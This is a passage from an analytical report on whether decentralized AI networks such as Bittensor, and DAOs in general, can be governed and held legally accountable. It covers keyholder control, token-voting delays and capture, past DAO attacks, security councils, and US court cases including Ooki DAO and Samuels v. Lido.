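The events that followed support Dare's general claim better than the four accusations do. Within hours of Covenant AI's announcement, Steeves wrote that Bittensor would "invent lock-based subnet ownership", and the rule was in force by July. According to *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), once a subnet is more than a year old, someone who locks up enough of its token can take ownership and the owner's share of emissions from the current owner.

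Each lock earns a score called conviction, which grows over time. After $t$ days, a permanent lock of $L$ tokens has a conviction of about

$$C(t) = L\,(1 - e^{-t/43})$$

Since August, a challenger has needed the highest score in the subnet and conviction worth 18% of the eligible tokens under a single key. Someone who locked 20% of the tokens would reach the 18% threshold after about 99 days. The owner has an advantage because tokens locked to the owner's key count in full immediately.

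Steeves announced a new rule about who can own a subnet, and three months later it applied to every subnet over a year old, with no on-chain vote. That doesn't prove he directs the keyholders, because they may have agreed with him. The idea wasn't a sudden reaction to Covenant AI's exit. Index.vn's *Bittensor plots recovery after internal drama crashes TAO token* reports that Steeves said Dare himself had worked on the mechanism before leaving the Opentensor Foundation.

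The ownership rule also affects oversight. If a regulator ordered a subnet's owner to adopt stricter safety rules, investors who disliked the rules could lock up tokens and replace the owner, possibly with someone anonymous.

### Who holds the code

A week before Covenant AI left, the Opentensor Foundation gave nine code repositories to a new organization called Latent 11, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026). The repositories included the main software kit and the command-line tool that participants use to interact with the network. BlockEden.xyz, which appears to be the only source for the transfer, warned that one organization now controlled software that everyone depended on. By comparison, at least five independent teams write the software that runs Ethereum's network.

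The arrangement didn't last long. By July, Bittensor's developers had put the blockchain's code, the software kit, the command-line tool and the documentation in a single repository under another name, RaoFoundation. RaoFoundation's GitHub page lists no public members. Latent Holdings, a company that calls itself one of the "Stewards of Bittensor", names the people it says built and maintain most of the code. Latent Holdings may be connected to Latent 11, but neither it nor BlockEden.xyz says so.

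None of these moves changed who controls the blockchain. The owner of a repository decides what goes into the official code, but the code has no effect on the chain until the keyholders sign it. Arbos describes an automatic check that a signed upgrade matches the version developers tested. The check protects against tampering, but the keyholders still decide what to approve. The identities of the three keyholders are therefore more useful to an investigator than a list of programmers.

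### Would the planned handover remove the operator?

The handover is well behind schedule. In slides on the Oklahoma Senate's website, the Opentensor Foundation (2023) listed "Sudo Decentralization" on its roadmap for 2023–2024. Steeves, known online as Const, stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February 2026, but TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* quotes him as saying "Not much will change". He later promised on-chain governance for the summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*.

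A draft of Bittensor's *Governance*, edited on 19 June, describes the new system as live from 24 June, but it did not launch then. Eight days before that edit, Taostats' *Governance* had said that the code was unfinished and had not reached the first test network. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on 3 August, says the system is still not in use. Bittensor lists upgrades up to October and several upcoming ones, but none introduces it. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* gives Steeves's target for governance as the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. ZippFeed's *Bittensor Founder*, an undated report, puts full decentralization 18 months away. It also says Steeves conceded that a small leadership group still steers development because it can move faster.

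Under the August plan, a change would go through these steps:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits it.
2. The triumvirate has seven days to vote. Two votes in favour send it on, and otherwise it fails.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have between 24 and 48 hours to object. Half the seats go to the wallets with the most stake and half to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices.
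4. If at least 75% of the reviewers vote yes, the change takes effect immediately. If at least 51% vote no, it fails. If neither happens, it takes effect when the time runs out.

The triumvirate's proposals pass by default. To block a bad one when all 32 seats are filled, 17 reviewers would have to notice it and vote against it within two days. The 16 largest stakers couldn't block it on their own, because they hold only half the seats. Some of those seats may also belong to the same person, since a rich holder can win several by dividing tokens among several wallets.

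This plan is also weaker than the February draft, which let each group of reviewers reject a proposal by a simple majority of only nine votes and replace one member of the triumvirate every six months. The August version gives them neither power. Membership changes would go through the same process as any other change, so the triumvirate's current members would vote first on their own replacement. The proposers might not be independent either. According to TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*, the foundation mainly controlled the accounts that could make proposals under an earlier draft.

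If Bittensor adopts this plan, the triumvirate will lose the power to change the network alone but keep a veto over every change. A government that could compel two of the three keyholders could still block upgrades. It could probably also pass one if it had a cooperative proposer and fewer than 17 reviewers objected. Until someone fills the reviewers' seats, the second vote won't restrain the triumvirate.

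The planned end of proof of authority would change more. Bittensor intends to let token holders back candidates to produce blocks, and those with enough support would replace the approved set. A regulator who wanted to stop the chain would then have to reach enough of those producers, possibly in several countries, instead of one foundation. Bittensor hopes to switch within about a year but gives no fixed date. The February roadmap lists two unsolved problems. Developers haven't decided how to pay the new producers, and the tool that hides pending transactions from traders relies on an encryption key that the block producer holds, which is acceptable only while people trust the producers.

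If both reforms happen, no single party will be able to stop Bittensor, but a small group will still be able to block changes to it. Holding that group responsible will depend on knowing who its members are. Winding up the foundation would make this harder, because it is currently the only named organization connected to all three keys.

### Ocean Protocol and Fetch.ai

People can use a DAO to hide their control over money just as easily as their control over software. The break-up of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance concerned control over money. Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed the alliance in 2024 and agreed to merge their tokens into Fetch.ai's token, FET. The Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew in October 2025.

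Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, then accused Ocean of converting about 661 million of its own tokens into about 286 million FET and moving most of the proceeds to exchanges and a trading firm. Sheikh said these tokens were meant for the community. Ocean denied wrongdoing and said the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, a separate legal entity. In November 2025 Fetch.ai and three token holders sued Ocean's foundation and founders in federal court in New York. They alleged, among other things, that the defendants had misled investors about the independence of OceanDAO, the organization that was supposed to control the tokens.

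Sheikh had earlier offered a $250,000 reward for information about who held the keys to OceanDAO's multisig, so even a business partner that had agreed to merge tokens with Ocean apparently didn't know. The plaintiffs still found people to sue because Ocean had a foundation and publicly known founders. A court can demand documents and testimony to determine whether those defendants controlled the tokens.

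SingularityNET's foundation is just as easy to identify. For Akash, io.net and Phala, as for Bittensor, the test of control is who can sign an upgrade and who can stop the machines that record payments.

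## Can token-holder voting do the work of an accountable operator?

A company that learns its chatbot is giving dangerous advice can take it offline within hours. A DAO has to hold a vote first, which can take seven weeks. Some DAOs can act within a day or so, but only because they have given emergency powers to a few people, who then do much of an operator's job.

There is little direct evidence from AI services on whether token-holder voting can do the work of an accountable operator. Bittensor has no on-chain voting yet, and according to Allen and colleagues, mainstream AI developers have not really adopted decentralized governance. Most of the evidence comes from DAOs that run financial software, where a bad vote costs money and somebody usually investigates.

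### From proposal to execution

In April 2026 somebody stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, a crypto investment service, and moved part of it to Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. A small group called the Arbitrum Security Council froze that part within days. Releasing it to the victims required a vote by Arbitrum's token holders. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, their proposal to release the money, gave this timetable:

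1. Token holders discuss the proposal on a public forum for a week.
2. They hold a non-binding poll, which takes another week.
3. Somebody submits the proposal on the blockchain, and voting opens three days later.
4. Voting lasts 14 days, or up to 16 if the proposal reaches its quorum, the minimum number of votes, in the last two days.
5. If the proposal passes, it waits eight days on Arbitrum, at least a week while the result passes to Ethereum, and three more days there.
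6. The contracts then carry out the change.

The steps take about 49 days in total. One of the first forum commenters asked whether anyone could speed this up, because victims with open loans might not be able to wait that long.

A second case has gone no faster. After hackers robbed the crypto exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, the council froze another batch of stolen tokens, and Binance asked for them back on 5 November. According to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), voting on the request was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. Even if the proposal passes, the tokens can't move until nearly eight weeks after the freeze.

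Arbitrum uses this procedure for changes to its core software. Other DAOs are quicker, and Compound, a lending protocol, takes about a week. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of 48 Ethereum DAOs with large treasuries. Half of them vote on the blockchain, where anyone can trigger a change that has passed. Nine of these 24 have no delay between a successful vote and its execution, and the others wait one to three days. The other half vote on an outside website and already have something close to an operator, because a trusted party, usually a multisig, has to carry out the result and can refuse.

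The delays give people who dislike a change time to take their money out before it happens. That is useful when a change could hurt them, but when an AI service is already harming people, the same delays prolong the harm. If a DAO with Arbitrum's timetable ran the network behind the medical chatbot in Lyon, the chatbot could keep telling patients to stop their heart drugs for seven weeks after somebody proposed removing it.

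Quorums have a similar effect, because holders who don't vote help to keep the service running. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance's proposal would return stolen property and that the first forum replies supported it. Even so, the proposal didn't reach its quorum of 150 million votes until 2 December, two days before voting closed. A proposal to remove a profitable AI service would probably have more trouble reaching quorum.

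### Five failures

The DAO, an investment fund, raised money on Ethereum in 2016. A flaw in its contract let an attacker withdraw the same balance repeatedly before the contract updated its records. Investors could see the money leaving but couldn't vote through a repair in time. Ethereum's developers and miners changed the blockchain itself so that investors could claim refunds. Some users rejected the change and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. The rescue worked because people outside The DAO controlled the blockchain it ran on.

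Steem, a blockchain for social media, lets token holders elect the parties that produce its blocks. *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* (Halaburda, 2025) describes how the entrepreneur Justin Sun used his large holdings to take control of Steem in 2020, and how opponents left to start a rival chain called Hive. Several exchanges also helped Sun by voting with their customers' tokens. Bittensor's plan to let token holders back candidates for block production would carry the same risk if exchanges hold a lot of its token, TAO.

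Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to hold its value at one dollar, had an emergency procedure that let two thirds of the votes pass a proposal after one day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal, waited a day and took out a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction. The attacker used the loan to buy enough votes to pass the proposal and immediately empty the treasury. Press reports at the time put the loss at about $182 million. Many DAOs now count only tokens that a voter held before voting began, which prevents flash-loan attacks. But a DAO that wants to withdraw an AI service quickly needs some kind of emergency procedure, and anyone who gains control of the vote can use it too.

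Tornado Cash's token holders never controlled its core code, but they did control a treasury and some surrounding contracts. In May 2023 an attacker told them that a new proposal worked like one they had already approved. The proposal contained a hidden function that let the attacker replace its code after the vote, and the new code gave the attacker enough votes to control the DAO. Voters could be fooled even more easily about an AI model, because a skilled programmer can at least read a smart contract, but nobody can tell from a model's parameters how it will answer a heart patient.

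In July 2024, Compound voted on proposal 289, through which a group of investors wanted to move treasury tokens, worth about $24 million according to press reports, into its own investment product. The group had already lost two votes, and this one needed no flaw or trick in the code. Pahari and colleagues traced more than 680,000 tokens that the group had bought or borrowed through 29 wallets over four months. People on Compound's forum suspected it of holding about 325,000.

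Fewer holders voted against the group each time, probably because they expected it to lose again. On the third attempt, 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. The group won with 682,191 votes, by a margin of fewer than 50,000. After negotiations, it gave up the money within days, and Compound's voters then appointed someone who could veto proposals. Only four of the 48 DAOs have rules to counter last-minute voting, such as extending a vote when the quorum is reached late.

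### Who holds the votes and who uses them

Compound's vote was unusually dramatic, but it is not unusual for so few people to decide a vote. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, measured holdings in the same 48 DAOs on 1 September 2025 and found that the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of them. Lui and Sun found that stake in Bittensor was similarly concentrated.

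Many tokens can't be used to vote. In 36 of the DAOs, a holder must first register a wallet, and on average only 21% of outstanding tokens (those neither in the treasury nor still locked up for staff and investors) were registered. Exchanges held more than 10% of outstanding tokens on average, and they mostly don't vote, partly because of public pressure. In 2022, Binance registered to vote in Uniswap, a trading protocol, but withdrew because of an outcry and called the registration a mistake. But Lido, which pools Ethereum stakes, doesn't require registration, and Pahari and colleagues say Binance holds enough of Lido's tokens to decide any vote there, so the weakness seen in Steem remains.

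Turnout is low, though researchers count it in different ways:

- *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, reports that the share of eligible voters who take part has fallen over time, to 1–2% in the latest votes that researchers analysed. In Uniswap and Compound, fewer than 10% of tokens take part in an average vote.
- *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) counts members instead of tokens. In the median DAO, 4.16% of members had ever voted or made a proposal on the blockchain. Smaller DAOs did better.

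Token holders who do vote may rarely reject proposals. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025), a study of more than 3,000 proposals in 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain, found that most of these DAOs approved more than 90% of proposals. That could mean that members agree, or that a few large holders decide the outcome.

*Slaying the Dragon* reviews a study of 872 DAOs, which found that in 7.54% of them, the project's own developers, administrators and other contributors had enough votes on average to decide outcomes alone.

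Concentrated voting power has an advantage for regulators. If ten holders have most of the votes, persuading or compelling those ten could be enough to get a service withdrawn. They may be hard to identify, since the figures are for wallets rather than people, but finding ten holders is a much smaller task than finding thousands.

### What a majority costs

Low turnout makes a majority cheap to buy. Take a DAO with 10 million votes outstanding, which is also the number of tokens Compound has, and suppose that 7% of them take part in a vote. That is 700,000 votes, so just over 350,000 decide the result. At $5 a token they cost about $1.75 million. In general, with $T$ votes outstanding, turnout $t$ and price $p$, a majority costs about

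$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{t\,T}{2}\,p$$

The formula counts the buyer's own votes as part of the 7% turnout. If the buyer instead adds votes to a DAO where 7% already turn out, and all of those voters object, the price doubles.

| Situation | Votes against | Votes needed | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% turnout, buyer included | just under 350,000 | just over 350,000 | $1.75 million |
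| The usual 7% all vote against the buyer | 700,000 | just over 700,000 | $3.5 million |
| Opposition on the scale of Compound's 2024 vote | at least 632,000 | 682,191 cast | $3.4 million |

Compound's defenders did turn up in 2024. Total turnout was about 13%, nearly twice the 7% in the example, and they lost anyway. (The table applies the example's price to Compound's votes; Compound's token was worth far more than $5 at the time.)

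Buying that many tokens would also push up the price. If the buyer paid an average of 50% more than the starting price, the cost would rise from $1.75 million to $2.6 million. Compound's buyers spread their purchases over months, which limits this effect and hides the plan. A high quorum can also raise the cost. If a proposal needed 400,000 votes in favour, the buyer would have to spend at least $2 million.

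Other omissions make the estimate too high. The buyer can sell the tokens after the vote. If the price had fallen by 40%, the loss on $1.75 million would be $700,000, and a buyer who had taken more than that from the treasury would still profit. Borrowing tokens is even cheaper than buying and reselling them, and about 17% of the Compound group's tokens were on loan.

Some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens for weeks or years, so that voters share any losses they cause. Pahari and colleagues found no case of anyone buying, or trying to buy, a majority of votes in these DAOs. But holders dislike long locks, and many hand their tokens to intermediaries that vote in their place. One of these intermediaries, Convex, has 53% of the votes in Curve, a large trading protocol.

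Token holders can defend against a hostile proposal only if somebody notices it. In August 2026, Binance's security staff spotted a proposal that seemed designed to take over a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, with less than 48 hours to go (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). The DAO had set a low bar for making proposals, and its warning came from an outside company that happened to be watching.

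Large networks would cost more to capture. If all TAO holders could vote and 7% did, a majority would cost about $104 million at September's price. But a supplier trying to save its own service from removal might not need to buy a majority, because it would already have allies among the holders who profit from that service.

### A vote on an AI service

Honest token holders also have reasons to keep a harmful service, because they gain when people use the network or when its token rises in price. The patient in Lyon probably owns no tokens and so has no vote, and couldn't put the matter on the ballot either. Arbitrum requires a proposer to have at least 1 million tokens' worth of votes, and 13 of the 48 DAOs accept proposals only from approved parties. A regulator without tokens would need a sponsor to submit a proposal.

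Shareholders in an ordinary AI company have the same conflict of interest, and the people it harms have no vote either. But a court can order the company's directors and managers to act regardless of what shareholders want, and a DAO may have nobody in that position.

Token holders sometimes have a financial reason to remove a harmful service. If newspapers traced patients' hospitalizations to a chatbot, holders might well vote to remove it because the scandal could sink the token's price. They have much less reason to act when the harm is hard to trace or when customers are paying for the harmful feature, as with a service that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

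*Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) argues, by contrast, that a few companies control AI and that a DAO would let a wider public decide which projects get money, what the terms of service are and who may use a system. Its main example is Google, where about 4,000 employees petitioned against military AI work in 2018 and persuaded managers to give up a contract. The employees had no binding vote, so managers could reverse that decision whenever they liked, whereas a DAO could have made the policy binding.

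Their argument depends on voters who represent the people an AI system affects, but so far DAOs have attracted a narrow group. Clifton and colleagues themselves cite an informal survey in which 79% of 422 participants were men between 20 and 40. They also concede that a coordinated group could buy control. (All three worked for Algovera, which used blockchain voting to fund AI projects and paid for the paper.) Binding votes would help the Google employees only if those employees, or people who agreed with them, held most of the tokens.

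Clifton and colleagues raise another difficulty that matters especially for dangerous services. Voters need to know what they are voting on, so a DAO has to describe the danger to many anonymous people. If somebody discovered that a model on the network gave usable instructions for a weapon, a proposal to remove it would publicize that fact for as long as the vote lasted, whereas a company can switch the model off first and explain later.

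### Vetoes and security councils

Defenders of DAOs can reply that most of these problems have known remedies. Delays give people time to react, a veto stops a malicious proposal and a security council handles emergencies. The evidence supports the defenders on attacks. Pahari and colleagues reviewed ten attempts to seize a DAO by acquiring its tokens. Five failed, all because a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. A veto helps only if its holder uses it, and in one of the successful attacks, on a DAO called Yuan Finance, the holder did nothing.

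Many DAOs still lack this protection. In 38 of the 48, somebody can cancel a proposal before it takes effect, but in some of those only the proposer can. Fifteen have nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. In seven of those fifteen, including Uniswap, anyone can also buy votes and use them immediately, and there is no defence against a last-minute surge of votes. Compound's system had all three weaknesses in 2024.

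Arbitrum's council shows how much faster a small group can act. It froze 30,766 ether from the KelpDAO theft, worth about $71.1 million, late on the Monday after the weekend theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains that members changed a contract on Ethereum so that they could send a transaction as if they were the thief, used it to move the money to an address nobody can spend from, and changed the contract back. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* dates the Binance theft to October 29, and the council froze the tokens within about a day.

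The council is not always that quick. Another notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), reports that in May the council took about 66 hours to repair a flaw in Arbitrum's voting contracts, though no money was at risk. An operator could match or beat that time. Still, 66 hours is a small fraction of 49 days, and the council could fix the flaw before telling the public.

Councils can also act before anything goes wrong. On 2 October 2026, the same council blocked the activation of new smart contracts of a type called Stylus because it feared AI-assisted attacks, but existing contracts kept working, according to 채 (2026), in *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*. An AI marketplace's council could use a similar power to close the network to new services while it investigated one, or to stop paying a service's suppliers, but it couldn't switch off the suppliers' own machines.

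These remedies work by taking decisions away from token holders. Nine of the Arbitrum council's 12 members can rewrite the network's core contracts without a vote. Forum users mostly welcomed the April freeze, but several pointed out that Arbitrum had published no rules on when the council may seize somebody's tokens, or on whether the police or a government can ask it to. A veto holder can also overrule a majority. At Venus, another lending protocol, the veto holder saved the treasury by cancelling a takeover proposal that most votes had supported.

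This concentration of power is useful for oversight. Token holders elect the council's members and Arbitrum publishes their names, so a regulator knows whom to contact. The members can change the network, so an order to them could have an effect. A council with those powers narrows both of Hu and Rong's gaps, but it gives up much of the decentralization that the DAO was supposed to provide.

The people involved seem to expect legal trouble. Aave Labs and colleagues promised to cover the council's members, without a cap, for any claims over the freeze or the release, even if the members had been grossly negligent. The promise excludes fraud and deliberate misconduct. This protection makes members more willing to act in an emergency, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

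Soon afterwards, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, the forum thread about the release, announced that a federal court in New York had allowed him to serve a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO". His clients held an unpaid court judgment against North Korea and wanted the frozen ether. A later post in *[Constitutional] AIP* quotes the court's order, under which the vote could go ahead and voting would not violate the notice. The ether could go to Aave LLC, which had agreed to obey the notice once it held the money.

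## Can the law hold a decentralized organization or its members responsible?

The restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO would make little sense if a DAO were only software, with nobody behind it to obey. Since 2022, American courts have repeatedly rejected the idea that a DAO is only software. One fined a DAO $643,542, and two others let people who had lost money sue token holders as partners in the business. These rulings are weaker than they look, because the fined DAO never defended itself and the other two rulings came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

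### The SEC's report on The DAO

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took the first official position in July 2017, in a *Report of Investigation* on The DAO, the investment fund that an attacker had robbed the year before. The fund had sold tokens for ether worth about $150 million. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities, which an issuer must normally register before selling. Under US securities law, an issuer can be any "person", including an unincorporated organization, so The DAO could be an issuer without being a company. The SEC chose not to bring charges, and no court reviewed its reasoning.

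Token holders could vote on where the money went, which complicated the question of whether the tokens were securities. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, an investment is a security if buyers expect to profit mainly from other people's work, and a holder who votes is arguably doing some of that work. The SEC thought the votes gave holders little real control, because curators chosen by the fund's creators decided which proposals could go to a vote, and the holders were too scattered and anonymous to organize.

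On this reasoning, a token holder without real influence is an investor, whom securities law protects. The later cases concern holders with more influence, who may owe money to other people.

### CFTC v. Ooki DAO

Starting in 2019, a company called bZeroX ran a trading protocol on Ethereum. Customers put up collateral and used borrowed money to bet on cryptocurrency prices, and bZeroX charged fees. It also held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and redirect customers' funds. In August 2021 bZeroX transferred control to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to use those powers. Customers could trade as before, but their fees now went into the DAO's treasury.

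The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading in the United States, alleged that the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, made the change because they thought a DAO would put the protocol beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022, the CFTC settled with bZeroX and the founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO the same day. According to the CFTC (2023), the settlement order also found the founders liable, as members of Ooki DAO, for any debts arising from the DAO's own violations.

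A court can't normally rule against a defendant that hasn't formally received the lawsuit. The CFTC couldn't find anyone to accept the papers for Ooki DAO, so it posted them in the help chat box on the DAO's website and on its discussion forum, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules* reports that Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that this was sufficient. He found that Ooki DAO knew about the case and that any failure to appear would be a strategic choice.

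In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), nobody appeared for Ooki DAO. On 8 June 2023, Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. An unincorporated association is, roughly, a group of people who agree to pursue a common purpose without forming a company. Orrick held that the Commission's allegations fitted that description under both California and federal law, so Ooki DAO was a person that could break the Act.

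Four outside parties, including the venture capital firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, filed briefs against the CFTC's position. They argued that token holders vote on governance but don't open trades for anyone. Judge Orrick replied that the holders controlled the protocol through its administrator keys, and he considered it irrelevant that none of them had handled a customer's order.

The judge found three violations: offering the trades outside a registered exchange, taking customers' orders without registering, and failing to check customers' identities. The maximum penalty was $214,514 for each violation, or $643,542 in total. (Kramer Levin's summary misprints the total as $634,542.) The judgment also permanently banned Ooki DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and ordered it to take down its website. The takedown order also applies to any company that hosts the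 site or provides its domain name.

The court also needed a link to the United States. Orrick relied on allegations that the protocol served American users, that holders had voted while in the country, and that the founders had worked for the DAO from there. A court would have fewer such links to rely on if a network's organizers stayed abroad, although serving American customers would still count.

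### What the Ooki judgment proves

In a default judgment the court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations without testing them. The CFTC's proposed order had a section called "Findings of Fact", but Orrick declined to adopt its contents as findings. The judgment therefore establishes that the CFTC's allegations, if true, describe an association breaking the law, but not how much say ordinary token holders had. The legal experts in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* say the judgment has limited power as a precedent. The four outside briefs did, however, give Orrick more opposing argument about whether anyone can sue a DAO at all than most defaults involve.

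No public record seems to show that Ooki DAO paid the penalty, but the order against its website did have an effect. According to a proposal that Lido DAO put to its token holders a year later, the judgment had led to successful takedowns of Ooki's web infrastructure. Orrick had written that removing the site "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect".

Smart contracts stay on Ethereum after a website disappears, and anyone with enough skill can call them directly unless a keyholder has paused them. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much trading continued. So the case closed the accountability gap, at least on paper, but narrowed the incapacitation gap only by cutting off customers who needed the website.

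### Token holders as partners

A judgment against a DAO is worth little to a victim if the treasury is empty or out of reach. In November 2021 somebody tricked a developer of bZx, Ooki's earlier name, into giving up access to private keys and stole about $55 million, according to press reports. The DAO offered victims replacement tokens, issued gradually, or "debt" tokens that the protocol was to buy back over time. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) describes how some victims instead sued, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, on the theory that bZx was a general partnership and that everyone who held its governance token was a partner.

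A general partnership can form without any paperwork. Under California law, one exists when two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they intend to form a partnership. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts. Suppose a court found that 40 people had run the medical chatbot as partners and awarded the patient €2 million. If the patient could find only one of them, that person would owe the whole sum and would have to pursue the other 39 for their shares. Even in a network full of pseudonyms, then, a plaintiff needs to identify only one partner with enough money to pay.

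In March 2023 a federal court in California let the *Sarcuni* case go ahead. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court ruled that the defendants who allegedly held governance tokens could be partners, and so potentially liable for negligence. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that the judge was especially critical of Kistner's remarks about using a DAO to avoid regulators. Goodwin's title goes further than the ruling, which didn't find any holder liable. No final judgment in the case seems to be public.

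The lawsuit against Lido tested a narrower version of the theory. Lido pools customers' ether, stakes it and keeps part of the rewards, about $50 million a year according to the complaint. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its LDO tokens on an exchange in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued because Lido had never registered them as securities. One of the three founders lived in Cyprus, another lived in a remote Australian territory, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that had bought LDO, claiming they had joined the founders' partnership.

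Lido DAO first had to decide whether to appear in court. The court treated it as having received the lawsuit on 27 June 2024, and Samuels's side also posted a *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* on Lido's forum. The DAO then had 14 days to respond, and a vote on what to do took seven of them. Its token holders could see that hiring a lawyer would make the DAO look like an organization that a court can punish, but also that staying silent hadn't protected Ooki. They approved up to 200,000 DAI (about $200,000) for a company called Dolphin to seek dismissal. Nobody voted against it, and the 51 million votes in favour came to about 5% of the billion LDO tokens that the founders had created.

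Dolphin then told the court that Lido was autonomous software that nobody owned or operated. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) rejected this because Lido allegedly held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. He called these "the actions of an entity run by people". He also doubted that Dolphin had standing to speak for an organization that Dolphin itself said didn't legally exist.

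The investors had better arguments. One was that a partner can normally join only with the other partners' consent, whereas anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria answered that partners may agree on different rules, and that the founders had effectively done so by designing a token that gives its buyers votes. The investors also pointed out that nobody had agreed to share profits and losses, but in California such an agreement is evidence of a partnership, not a requirement. A partner also needn't control the business alone, as long as the partnership as a whole does.

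Samuels didn't claim that every holder was a partner, only those able to take a meaningful part in running Lido. Chhabria went through the four firms separately:

| Investor | Main allegations | Ruling in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million LDO, guided Lido's development and contributed code | Case continues |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought LDO for $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance | Case continues |
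| Dragonfly | Bought LDO for $25 million, then used its votes to approve a further sale to itself | Case continues, though a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | Joined a purchase of 30 million LDO; a founder praised Lido | Dismissed |

Buying tokens and praising the project was not enough to make Robot Ventures a partner. ForkLog quotes Miles Jennings, general counsel of a16z Crypto, as saying that any participation, "even posting in a forum", could now make a DAO's members liable for one another. Jennings was describing a loss by his own side, since a16z Crypto is Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business, and the ruling on Robot Ventures doesn't support his reading very well. Chhabria did leave open the possibility that later evidence would widen the partnership to everyone who had voted, or even everyone who held LDO, or shrink it to the founders.

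DL News reported that the decision only lets the case continue and doesn't bind other judges. The latest published step appears to be a September 2025 ruling in which the court refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. Donoho (2025) explains in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* that the request came too late, after months of litigation.

In February 2025 another federal court, the appeals court in New York, limited who can be held responsible in *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, a case about Uniswap's developer. According to Donoho, the court found that a developer who only writes the smart contracts that let strangers trade isn't the seller of the tokens they trade. The ruling concerned who counts as a seller under securities law, so it doesn't contradict the partnership cases. But it suggests that a programmer who publishes a network's code and leaves is much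 safer legally than an investor who stays and helps run it.

### What a legal wrapper changes

A DAO can protect its members by setting up a legal entity, known as a wrapper. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that a general partnership offers no liability protection, so holders who take an active part in governance may be personally liable. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. In March 2024 it created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for DAOs that don't want to look like companies.

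A DUNA needs at least 100 members, who can join by holding a token. It can own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and its members don't owe its debts merely because they are members. But it must have a nonprofit purpose. It may earn money and pay people reasonable amounts for their work, including voting, but it can't distribute profits to members the way a company pays dividends. Lido had left open the option of paying its earnings to LDO holders, which would be hard to do as a DUNA.

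Uniswap's token holders voted in September 2025 to adopt a DUNA and set aside tokens worth about $16.5 million for taxes and legal defence. A legal entity must file tax returns, which someone has to sign.

Whether victims gain from a wrapper depends on who the members are and how much is in the treasury. If the patient in Lyon won €2 million from a DUNA with €300,000, the patient could not recover the other €1.7 million, even if a rich and well-known venture fund were a member. If a DAO had a large treasury and entirely anonymous members, the patient would be better off if it were a DUNA, because nobody could find the members to make them pay personally.

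A wrapper gives a regulator a legal entity to send orders to, but an order to a DUNA can change a network only if the DUNA, or somebody under its authority, holds the keys that control it. Lido's founders had set up some companies, but only to operate a website, and the companies disclaimed any control over Lido in their documents. The companies neither protected the investors nor gave Samuels a useful defendant. Wrappers are also voluntary, so the founders who most want to escape the law are the least likely to use one properly.

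### Tests that look for control

Under partnership law, responsibility depends on who ran a business together. Financial regulators have developed a more direct approach, the control test, which identifies who can actually change or restrict a system, regardless of what the system is called.

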